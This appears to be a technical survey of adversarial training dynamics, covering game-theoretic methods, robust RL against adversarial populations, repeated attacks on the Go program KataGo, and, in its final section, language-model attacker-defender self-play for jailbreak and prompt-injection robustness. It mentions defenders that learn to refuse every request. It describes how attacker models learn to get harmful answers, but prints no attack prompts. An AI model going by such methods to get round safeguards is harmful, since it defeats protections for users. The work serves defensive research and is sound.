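The bound on the duality gap relies on expected payoff being linear in the probabilities of a mixture, but a defender trained on one pool of past attacks plays a pure strategy. Suppose the stored attacks in matching pennies are half heads and half tails. Every reply has an average payoff of zero, so a defender trained on the pool may show heads every time. Its exploitability is 1, compared with 0 for an even mixture.

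Training one classifier on pooled attacks can do better than mixing classifiers if a single robust classifier exists. If two classifiers each fail completely against the attack the other resists, an even mixture of them fails half the time against either attack, but one network trained on both attacks might resist both. The linear game that Balcan and colleagues study has a robust equilibrium with a single classifier, so a defender there doesn't need to randomize.

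A mixture also protects the defender only if the attacker has to choose an attack before the defender randomly draws a classifier. An attacker who learns which classifier the defender has drawn can attack that one.

Averaging weights can also fail because two networks may compute the same function with different weights. For example, a network with two hidden units might output max(0, a₁x) + max(0, a₂x). It computes the absolute value of x whether its weights (a₁, a₂) are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), but averaging those two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and the network then always outputs zero.

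This cannot happen for a linear classifier with hinge loss, because the loss is convex in the weights. The averaged classifier therefore does at least as well as the mixture against any fixed attack. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Pan's averaged network probably stayed robust through a collapse because it averaged versions from one stretch of a single run, whose weights were still close together.

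### Pooling evasive spam

The regret bound doesn't apply to pooling, but a different guarantee can. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) consider a filter that separates malicious messages from harmless ones. Senders of malicious messages alter them to get through, but alterations have a cost, and a message that still gets caught is worth nothing to the sender.

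Their procedure, called RAD, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier on all the data collected so far.
2. For each malicious example in the original data, compute the altered version that the attacker would send against this classifier.
3. Add every altered version that is not already in the data, and keep all the old ones.
4. Stop when there is nothing new to add. Otherwise, return to the first step.

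Let A(β) be the total loss of a classifier with parameters β when the attacker responds to it, and let P(β) be its loss on the pooled data. Both include the same penalty on large parameters. If the procedure stops at β*, then

$$\min_\beta A(\beta)\;\le\;A(\beta^*)\;\le\;P(\beta^*)$$

The second inequality holds because the pool already contains all the attacker's best replies to β*. P(β*) therefore includes everything in A(β*), plus the nonnegative losses on the original malicious examples and older attacks. If the final training loss is low, the classifier withstands this attacker on the training examples. This argument does not require an equilibrium or a zero-sum game.

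The guarantee holds only if the procedure runs until it has nothing new to add and the program computes the reply the real attacker would choose. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen also warn that the guarantee is lost if the defender removes old attacks or changes their weight, for example to restore the original balance between malicious and harmless messages.

That last condition shows the disadvantage of the uneven weights in Pérolat and colleagues' method. RAD counts every stored attack in full. But if the newest attack has a weight of only 8%, the average loss over the pool can be 0.1 while the loss on that attack is 1.2. At a weight of 0.05%, a low average is almost no evidence that the loss on that attack is low.

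If only finitely many altered messages are possible, RAD must eventually stop rather than cycle forever, because its pool of stored attacks can only grow. Stopping could take a very long time in principle, as in Charles and colleagues' example of full retraining, but RAD needed only 5 to 20 rounds in Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's experiments. The final loss may still be high if the classifier cannot fit all the stored attacks at once.

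Finding the attacker's exact best reply is often infeasible, so Li, Vorobeychik and Chen approximate it with a search that improves one feature at a time from several random starting points. If the search misses the best reply with probability q for each of B malicious examples, the bound on the number of errors grows by about qB plus a margin for chance. In their tests, q fell quickly as they added starting points.

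They first compared RAD with an earlier method that minimizes the attacked loss A(β) directly but can handle only 10 to 30 features. On Enron emails with 30 features, RAD was nearly as accurate and much faster. They then tested logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network, using 2,000 features for Enron and 784 for MNIST digits. Without retraining, performance fell sharply when the attacker's penalty for altering data was small. With RAD, performance hardly depended on the penalty, and accuracy on unaltered data was never significantly worse.

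Most of these tests used the same search for training and evaluation, so they don't show whether a stronger attacker would do better. Two checks partly address this. In the first, RAD still worked when the defender assumed the wrong cost function for the attacker. The second used ten spam and phishing emails that people had rewritten to get past a filter. RAD, trained on a model of how people evade filters, caught more of the rewritten emails than the ordinary filter did. However, ten emails is a small sample, and the human evaders were much weaker than the automated search.

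## Several opponents instead of one: simulated robots and Go

In games and robot control, the attacker is usually a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Both sides learn their policies by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and shift toward those that earned more reward. Unlike a stored image pattern, such an attacker can react to the defender, but it takes a long time to train, so researchers have often trained a defender against only one.

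### A robot that leans into the wind

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how training against a single attacker can leave a defender exploitable. A robot learns to walk east while an attacker pushes it from the side, like wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It then walks well in that wind but can fall over in a south wind or in calm air.

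Adding random noise to the attacker's pushes hardly helps. With a little noise, the pushes still come from the same direction, and with a lot, they cancel out. Either way, the robot never faces a strong, steady push that might come from either side.

A small game with invented payoffs makes the problem precise. The table gives the defender's reward.

| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
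|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 2 | −4 |
| Lean south | −4 | 2 |
| Walk carefully | 1 | 1 |

Alternating best responses produces the same four-step cycle as in matching pennies, with the robot always leaning into the previous wind. Walking carefully guarantees a reward of 1, the value of the game, but a defender that adapts fully to one fixed wind at a time will never choose it, because it is never the best response to a single wind.

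If the attacker instead picks a side at random before each walk, leaning scores −1 on average and careful walking becomes the defender's best response. Only the attacker has to randomize in this game.

### Attackers that learn together

Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the single attacker with a small population. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), the program picks one attacker at random, and that attacker adds its own signals to the robot's motor commands until the episode ends. If R(θ, φᵢ) is the robot's expected total reward with parameters θ against attacker i with parameters φᵢ, the objective is

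$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\theta,\phi_i)$$

All the policies learn at the same time, and each attacker learns only from the episodes it took part in. The robot's commands range from −1 to 1, and an attacker can add or subtract at most 0.25. The program limits the two signals separately, so the robot cannot cancel a push by holding its own command at the maximum. The objective does not reward the attackers for differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on different random starting parameters and noise in training to keep them diverse.

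In tests, the trained robots also faced attackers from other training runs that differed only in their random seed. Robots trained against one attacker earned high rewards against that attacker but did extremely badly against attackers from other runs. Robots trained against three attackers held up against the attackers from every run.

The first half of this result is strong evidence of overfitting to one opponent, but the second half is harder to interpret. The total amount of training was fixed, so each of the three attackers had about a third as much experience as a single attacker and may have been weaker. The swaps also stayed within each group, so the robots trained against three attackers never faced the attackers that had defeated the robots trained against only one.

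Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers may have been weaker, and they point to a second test, on eight tasks with altered friction that none of the robots had trained on. Hopper has one leg, Half-Cheetah has two and Ant has four. The table shows mean reward over ten training runs. Domain randomization is an alternative method that varies the simulated robot's mass and friction at random during training, without an attacker.

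| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Only Hopper shows a large benefit from adding attackers. On Half-Cheetah, the gain from one attacker to three is smaller than the usual variation between runs. On Ant, three attackers improve the reward by 2%, and five do no better than one.

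The Hopper average also hides an uneven result. On five of the eight tasks, training against three attackers raised the reward from about 1,150 to about 2,200. On the other three tasks, it raised the reward only from about 500 to 600, while domain randomization earned around 1,600 on all eight. The two methods have nearly the same average, but training against the population left a weakness that its attackers had evidently not exploited.

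Hopper's reward on the held-out tasks rose as the number of attackers increased to three, then roughly declined in tests with up to eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each attacker got too little training, though they did not isolate the cause.

They also say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why populations help. The attackers together may approximate a mixed strategy, or a larger group may be more likely to include a strong attacker. They ask whether one attacker with its own source of randomness would work as well. In the wind game, such an attacker would work as well if it chose a side at random once per episode and kept to it.

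In the wind game, training against several attackers does not guarantee that the robot learns to walk carefully. It does learn this if two attackers blow from opposite sides. But if both happen to blow from the north, the robot leans north, and both attackers then have the same reason to switch to the south. Attackers that learn at the same time can keep cycling in this way because the population keeps no copies of its old strategies.

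Vinitsky and colleagues compared only the final policies from separate runs, so we cannot tell from their comparison whether any robot cycled during training. Training against too few opponents explains their results better than cycling does, at least on Hopper.

### The double oracle method

Another approach, called double oracle, keeps every past opponent and calculates how much weight to give each. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work by McMahan and colleagues in 2003 on planning against an adversary. The name comes from its use of an oracle, a procedure that finds a best response, for each side.

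1. Give each side a list containing one strategy.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which both sides can use only the strategies on their lists. The solution is an equilibrium mixture for each side.
3. For each side, search the full game for a best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Add any new best responses to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither side can improve.

In the wind game this takes four rounds.

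| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Defender's reward | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lean north | North | Lean north, north wind | 2 | South wind |
| 2 | Lean north | North, south | Lean north, south wind | −4 | Lean south |
| 3 | Lean north, lean south | North, south | Both sides mix evenly | −1 | Walk carefully |
| 4 | All three | North, south | Walk carefully, evenly mixed wind | 1 | None |

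The first two rounds follow the cycle. In round 3, the method still has both winds on the attacker's list, so the defender must respond to a mixture of them and learns to walk carefully.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out that several training schemes differ only in the mixture of opponents that each new strategy trains against. Training only against the latest opponent gives alternating best responses, weighting all previous opponents equally gives fictitious play, and weighting them by their equilibrium probabilities gives double oracle.

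### What double oracle guarantees

In a finite two-player game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium. Each round adds at least one new strategy to a player's list, and the number of strategies is finite, so the process must stop. It stops when neither player has a better reply in the full game, which means the equilibrium over the listed strategies is also an equilibrium of the full game.

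This can take a very long time. In rock-paper-scissors, the method has to list all three moves because the only equilibrium uses all of them. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the method can be slow even when the equilibrium is a single move. In one of the paper's games, both players name a number up to some maximum. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one.

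The only equilibrium is for both players to name the maximum. But if the largest number listed so far is 7, the best response is 8, because it earns 2 points against 7 while any larger number earns 1, so the lists grow by one number at a time. If the players choose their numbers as 20 binary digits and start from zero, the method needs about a million rounds, even though the game takes only a short description.

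In this game, the latest strategy still loses 2 points to the next number, just as the first one did, so its exploitability doesn't fall until the maximum is on the list. A cross-play table would nevertheless look excellent, because every new strategy beats all the earlier ones and no old weakness returns.

Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough to reach strong play in practice, even in very large games. But according to Bighashdel and colleagues, exploitability can rise in every round until the last. Some variants therefore use the least exploitable mixture of the listed strategies instead of the restricted equilibrium.

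### Learned best responses

For a robot or a complex game, nobody can search all possible policies for the best response. Lanctot and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that approximates the best response, and they estimate the payoffs by playing the listed policies against one another. They call this framework policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

Bighashdel and colleagues explain that PSRO with equilibrium mixtures still converges in a finite game if training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists and the rounds continue long enough. In practice, researchers stop much sooner, often when training fails to find an improvement. If a learner failed to discover careful walking in round 3 of the wind game, it would stop with an even mixture of the two leans. It would appear to have solved the game, but its reward would be −1 instead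 of 1.

Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster, parallel version on laser tag, a game in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. They first trained pairs of players independently, then matched players from different runs. The pair's combined score fell by 34% on a small map and by 72% on a larger one. With the parallel version of PSRO, it fell by only 5.5% and 15%. (A hit earned a point without costing the other player one, so the game was not zero-sum and the drop measures reliance on a familiar opponent, not exploitability.)

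In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural version of fictitious play, but then leveled off at a higher value. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because PSRO chooses one whole policy at the start of a game, while the other method learns how to mix actions at each decision. PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents, so it may have traded some safety for being better at exploiting mistakes.

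AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included "exploiter" agents designed to find weaknesses in the main program.

### Populations tested with new attackers

Attackers swapped in from other training runs are an easier test of a defender than a new attacker trained against it. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) uses the harder test to compare training against a population of opponents with self-play, in which a policy trains against itself or, in a game with two different roles, against a single policy playing the other role.

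Earlier work by Gleave and others had shown why training against several opponents matters. In a game between simulated humanoids, an attacker could win by falling over and curling into a ball, which somehow destabilized the opponent. More training gave the opponent a narrow defense: it could beat that attacker, but a newly trained one defeated it again. The extra training also made the opponent forget some of what it had learned, so it played worse against normal opponents.

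Czempin and Gleave suspected that the attackers had not been diverse enough. They alternated between training a population of attackers against a frozen defender and training the defender against all the frozen attackers. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues, they gave every attacker as much training as the defender, so a population of n attackers takes n + 1 times as much training as the defender alone.

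Czempin and Gleave made laser tag zero-sum by taking a point from the player who was hit. A new attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a defender trained by self-play for 25 million steps. Training the defender against a larger population of opponents generally slowed the attack, which took almost twice as many steps with 80 opponents. But attackers that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained defenders on average, while attackers of self-play defenders got worse with long training. Czempin and Gleave attribute that decline to unstable attacker training, so it is poor evidence that self-play is safer.

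The balance of computation is also much less favorable to the defender than the step counts suggest. Training against 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps. Even the longest attack tested, at 50 million steps, used less than 3% of that, whereas attacking a self-play defender took up to 60% of the steps used to train it. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation can still be worthwhile, because a company can limit how often outsiders query its model and usually has more computing power than they do.

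Defenders needed far fewer opponents in the second game, Simple Push, where training with two worked as well as training with sixteen. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. Both can also send meaningless signals, which Czempin and Gleave added because they could not find a successful attack without them. An attacker in the informed role earned almost twice the normal return against a self-play opponent that had trained for as long as it had. It gained no advantage over defenders trained with a population until it had trained longer than they had.

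Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push, like the wind game with its two winds, has only a handful of broad strategies. Self-play there seems to have provided too few opponents. In laser tag, 80 opponents may have been too few, or too similar, since they differed only in their random starting parameters. Neither experiment compared defenders and attackers from successive rounds, so neither can show a cycle.

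Recent work gives more reason to distrust a defense tested against only a few attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with six defenses and 432 versions of one learned attack, each trained with different settings. The settings that worked best against one defense often failed against others. Earlier studies had tried far fewer settings, in some cases only 30, so they may have overestimated robustness.

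*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a narrow defense in a setting with more than two parties. The defenders retrained for a particular number of hostile agents, and their robustness collapsed when the attackers also retrained and their number changed.

### Repeated attacks on a Go program

Go is a useful test because its programs are far stronger than any human and the game is exactly zero-sum. KataGo, a leading open-source program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. A recent version is already superhuman at 64 visits.

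In earlier work, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateur players could beat the attacker. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and the attacker surrounds and captures it. This is called the cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, not because of cycles in training.

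KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers that could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. Against the December 2023 version, one attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with another ring. A second won 91% at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

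KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May 2024 the attacks' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues trained a third attacker, which used a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. KataGo failed against a new variation each time, but the attacks it had learned to resist did not start working again, so this is a narrow defense rather than a cycle.

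### Nine rounds of training in Go

Tseng and colleagues next tried to exhaust the variations by training a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. They started from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender.

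The defenders learned quickly. With 256 visits, each beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, though it rarely reached 100%. With very few visits, the defenders remained vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues also made a full cross-play table, which most of the image experiments lack, and found no sign of a cycle or of forgetting. With at least 16 visits, a defender typically beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones. The attackers usually beat all the earlier defenders.

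A likely reason is that the defender's training data held so many games that those from every earlier round stayed in use, as old attacks do in fictitious play. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this. The attacker's older games did drop out of its training data, but it still beat the earlier defenders, so its newer attacks must have worked on them too.

The style of attack appeared to cycle, but no old weakness had returned in the defender. The group inside the ring was small in round 1, very large in round 2 and small again by round 4, and the final defender beat the attackers from all of those rounds.

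The next attackers were more successful. The table shows three that trained against the final defender. Training times are in days on one V100 graphics processor and include training the network each attacker started from.

| Attacker | Training | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the sequence | 7,337 days | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, from an early version of the original attacker | 1,401 days | 81% | 4% | – |
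| New, from the finished original attacker | 2,434 days | 91% | 5% | – |

All three found another variation of the ring. An amateur can defend against any of these attacks, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. The defender had learned to handle particular rings but not the general rule, so it beat the attacks it had seen and lost to new ones, as in Zhang and Sandholm's number game.

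The defense made attacks harder when the defender searched deeply. The original attacker eventually won at high visit counts, whereas both new ones stalled. But the weakness still existed, since the ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also warn that the stalled attackers might have improved suddenly with more training, as the original one did after a few hundred processor-days of little progress.

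The first new attacker used a reported 5% of the defender's training compute, but most of that compute went into KataGo's original training. The nine rounds of defense, including training the eight attackers used in them, took about 4,400 days of compute. The new attacker needed about a third as much.

Weak attackers may also have held the defender back. Those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they trained against, but the ninth attacker later beat those defenders, which suggests that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Each attacker also started from the previous one, so the nine used a narrow range of strategies. Training against too few different opponents is a plausible cause of the main result, a narrow defense.

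The network's design does not seem to explain the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals, but an attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues report that the combination was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

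They consider self-play a likelier cause. A program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its misjudgment of rings. They suggest PSRO as one way to find such weaknesses automatically, along with methods of training attackers that need less compute.

The computing time required would be a serious obstacle at present. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 processor-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or about 570 per attacker. At that rate, a hundred rounds of PSRO would need about 57,000 processor-days for the attackers alone, more than two and a half times what it took to train the original KataGo network.

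## Language models trained by attacker-defender self-play

Attackers can make a language model misbehave using only text. In jailbreaking, they reword a harmful request until the model answers it. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in an email or web page the model will read. Developers usually collect such attacks and train the model to resist them, but people then find new ones. Several groups have therefore trained a second language model that writes attacks and keeps learning as the defender improves. As in Go, both sides carry their skills from one round to the next, so they could cycle.

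### One round of the game

Most systems for jailbreak training repeat four steps.

1. The attacker receives a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning makes each side's higher-scoring outputs more likely.

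A common method for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The program samples several outputs for the same request and compares each reward rᵢ with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Outputs with a positive advantage Aᵢ become more likely. If one of four attacks succeeds and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful attack gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attack gets −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them, so a defender that beats every attack can stop the attacker's training.

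Without the harmless seeds, a defender could win by refusing every request. The table gives the defender's rewards in *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026). Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total.

| Request and answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful, answered harmfully | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
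| Harmless, answered | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless, refused | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything earns an average reward of 1.0, while one that tells them apart earns 1.5. The attacker also gains by making harmless requests look suspicious, so the defender practices answering them. When Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plain harmful requests without an attacker, it answered only 49.6% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, down from 99.2% before training.

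### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) introduces a system called Self-RedTeam. A single model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. In each role, it can reason privately before writing the text that the other role sees.

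They also prove a theorem about an idealized version of the game. The judge gives −1 to an unsafe answer and a reward between 0 and 1 to a safe one. If the attacker and defender are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt y satisfies

$$r\big(y,\pi_D^*(y)\big)\ge 0$$

so the judge considers it safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time, giving the defender a reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as much damage, so the defender's expected reward is −1. But a defender that refuses everything gets at least 0 against any attacker. The defender could therefore gain by refusing everything, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

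The argument assumes that a refusal counts as a safe but unhelpful answer and earns zero reward. It also assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee convergence. Training may still be far from equilibrium when neither side can improve by small steps, as Hamm and Mehra showed with their attack networks.

If the defender randomizes, the proof guarantees only a nonnegative average reward. A defender whose answers to some prompt scored +1 half the time and −1 the other half would meet this guarantee, though half of those answers would be unsafe. Wen and colleagues address this with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Its answers must then all be safe, because every prompt has a safe answer. But training covers only a tiny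 share of possible prompts, so this equilibrium is even harder to reach.

The idealized game also gives the defender little reason to cycle, because a language model reads the request before answering. In matching pennies, by contrast, the defender must choose before seeing the attacker's coin. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out that if the defender could set its answer to each request separately, its best policy would not depend on the attacker.

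A real model uses the same parameters for all requests, so training it against one attack also changes its answers to other requests and can undo an earlier defense. Ambiguous wording could also cause cycling. If the same request could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses each kind of seed, which the attacker can change.

### Dips, recoveries and saved checkpoints

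The clearest evidence on whether cycling occurs in real training comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026), which describes an attacker that specializes in prompt injection. Training this attacker took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack, and it earns no reward if it changes text that a real attacker could not reach.

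Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller, controlled runs, in which the attacker tried to make a model break its developer's instructions. The attack's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The defender's robustness on held-out tests still rose almost steadily, which would not happen if it were only replacing one weakness with another in a cycle like the swings in Hamm and Mehra's digit experiment. Simple attack strategies also tended to appear before complex ones.

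They then scored saved attackers against saved defenders. Later attackers beat nearly all the defender checkpoints more often than earlier attackers did. The results show no sign of a cycle like the invented three-round example at the start, where the best attacker against a late defender would be an early one.

These results leave open whether the defender forgot anything. An early attacker could regain some success against later defenders and still do worse than the newest attacker. Tracking a single attacker's success rate across successive defenders would detect this. But a saved attacker can probe the defender it faces and write new attacks, so replaying old attacks word for word would better test whether old weaknesses return. Cycles shorter than the gap between checkpoints could also go unnoticed.

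Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from a full-scale run against other GPT-5 models, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models as on the later ones. Like the Go attackers, GPT-Red found attacks that still worked on older defenders.

The smaller systems show no clear cycle either. In Self-RedTeam, the defender started out weak and improved steadily while the attacker's success declined. But those curves are averages of three runs, so swings at different times could have canceled out. Wen and colleagues also tested attackers from several stages of training against defenders from several stages, using 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early on, then progressed more and more slowly. Wen and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, but the result would be the same if the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack.

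### Attackers that settle on one tactic

An attacker that faces a frozen defender gains little from exploring once it finds an attack that works. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into a published list of 35 tactics. Against a frozen defender, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6, probably because the defender learned to resist whichever tactic the attacker used most, so repeating it stopped working.

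This collapse can happen even when the defender keeps learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) presented AdvGRPO, which uses GRPO to train a separate attacker and defender. The attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame a request even as the defender adapted. The defender's error rate was then 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, but 24.0% on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's narrow range explains the weakness on DAN.

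They tried two remedies that encourage randomness in the attacker's choice of words. One slightly increased variety but was difficult to tune. The other kept the randomness of individual words stable, but the dominant strategy didn't change. Because an attacker can phrase one idea in many ways, they suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI found that training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, kept the attacks varied. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

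The nine defenders were not learning, so variety in the attacks does not require both sides to adapt. Facing several defenders broadens the attacker's experience, whereas the robot-control experiments used several attackers to broaden the defender's. The defender being trained benefits only if it then faces the varied attacks.

### Training schedules

The main systems differ in how many models they train and when they update them.

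| System | Models | Schedule | Reported dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Both roles update together | Defender improves steadily |
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | Two | Both update together | Stable with preference learning, erratic with GRPO |
| MAGIC | Two | One side is frozen, switching every 15 steps | Attacker improves early, then stalls |
| AdvGRPO | Two | One side is frozen, switching every 10 steps | Rewards fluctuate until about step 500 |
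| GPT-Red | One attacker, many defenders | All train together | Attack success dips and recovers |

Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but training for the two roles pushes its parameters in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues found that they had to normalize the rewards for each role separately. Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

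Their own system, AdvGame, uses two models and a game that is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum version, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. The convergence guarantees for zero-sum games therefore don't apply.

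AdvGame uses preference learning, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The researchers consider this more reliable than scoring each answer separately. The table shows how often fixed attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, after different kinds of training. WildJailbreak is another collection of adversarial requests. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged the answers.

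| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with preference learning | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Same, but the attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Same, but the judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
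| Same, but without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The third row is the closest match to Self-RedTeam with separate models. It does better, especially on WildJailbreak, but switching to preference learning brings a larger gain on HarmBench and DAN. The attacker's reward also differs between the two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing parameters.

In AdvGame, averaging the models' weights mattered more than training the attacker. AdvGame keeps a moving average of each model's weights, uses the averaged models to write the attacks and answers for training, and releases the averaged models. Without averaging, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 19.9%, while training against an attacker that never learned to jailbreak raised it only to 5.1%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to recent changes when their weights aren't averaged.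 At the reported setting, the average covers at most about the last 20 updates, so it smooths recent swings but does not preserve old opponents.

The run with separate scores shows that training logs can be misleading. Its rewards on validation data looked better than with paired comparisons, partly because a different judge computed them, but the defender did worse on all three outside benchmarks. As with gradient masking, training improved the measured score without making the model as robust as the score implied.

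Paulus and colleagues found that GRPO was erratic when both models updated together, and that the defender's performance declined over time. AdvGRPO was more stable, but its alternating schedule may not be the reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared phases of ten steps with phases of one step, using three random seeds for each. The success rate on HarmBench was 4.9 ± 1.2% with long phases and 6.0 ± 1.8% with short ones. On WildJailbreak, it was 21.8 ± 5.4% with long phases and 22.9 ± 6.6% with short ones. These differences are well within the variation between seeds.

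The attacker's starting skill seemed to matter more. When AdvGRPO began with an untrained attacker, the success rate on WildJailbreak was 32.1 ± 16.9%. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones, so the defender dominates from the start. Wang and Yu had the same problem with image classifiers and gave their attack network extra steps. AdvGRPO instead trains the attacker alone before training it jointly with the defender, and MAGIC starts its attacker on worked examples.

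The stability reported for AdvGRPO does not rule out cycling. Bullwinkel and colleagues call all their variants stable because the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests throughout, but a defender could stay helpful while cycling among weaknesses to attack. The comparison runs also lasted only 300 steps, while rewards in their example run fluctuated until about step 500.

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO all train the defender against the current attacker or a recent average of it. None keeps the pool of older attackers that fictitious play would use. GPT-Red's attacker trains against past defenders, so it faces a longer history of opponents than the defender does.

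In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) propose a population of attackers and a population of defenders that take turns evolving. Every attacker would face every defender, and each strategy's score would combine its results against all opponents. The idea comes from war-game simulations, and Raj and Deb report no experiment with language models. With 50 strategies on each side, one generation would need 2,500 matches, each with at least one call to a language model. They leave open whether the process would still converge with many more populations.

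### Does co-training beat static data?

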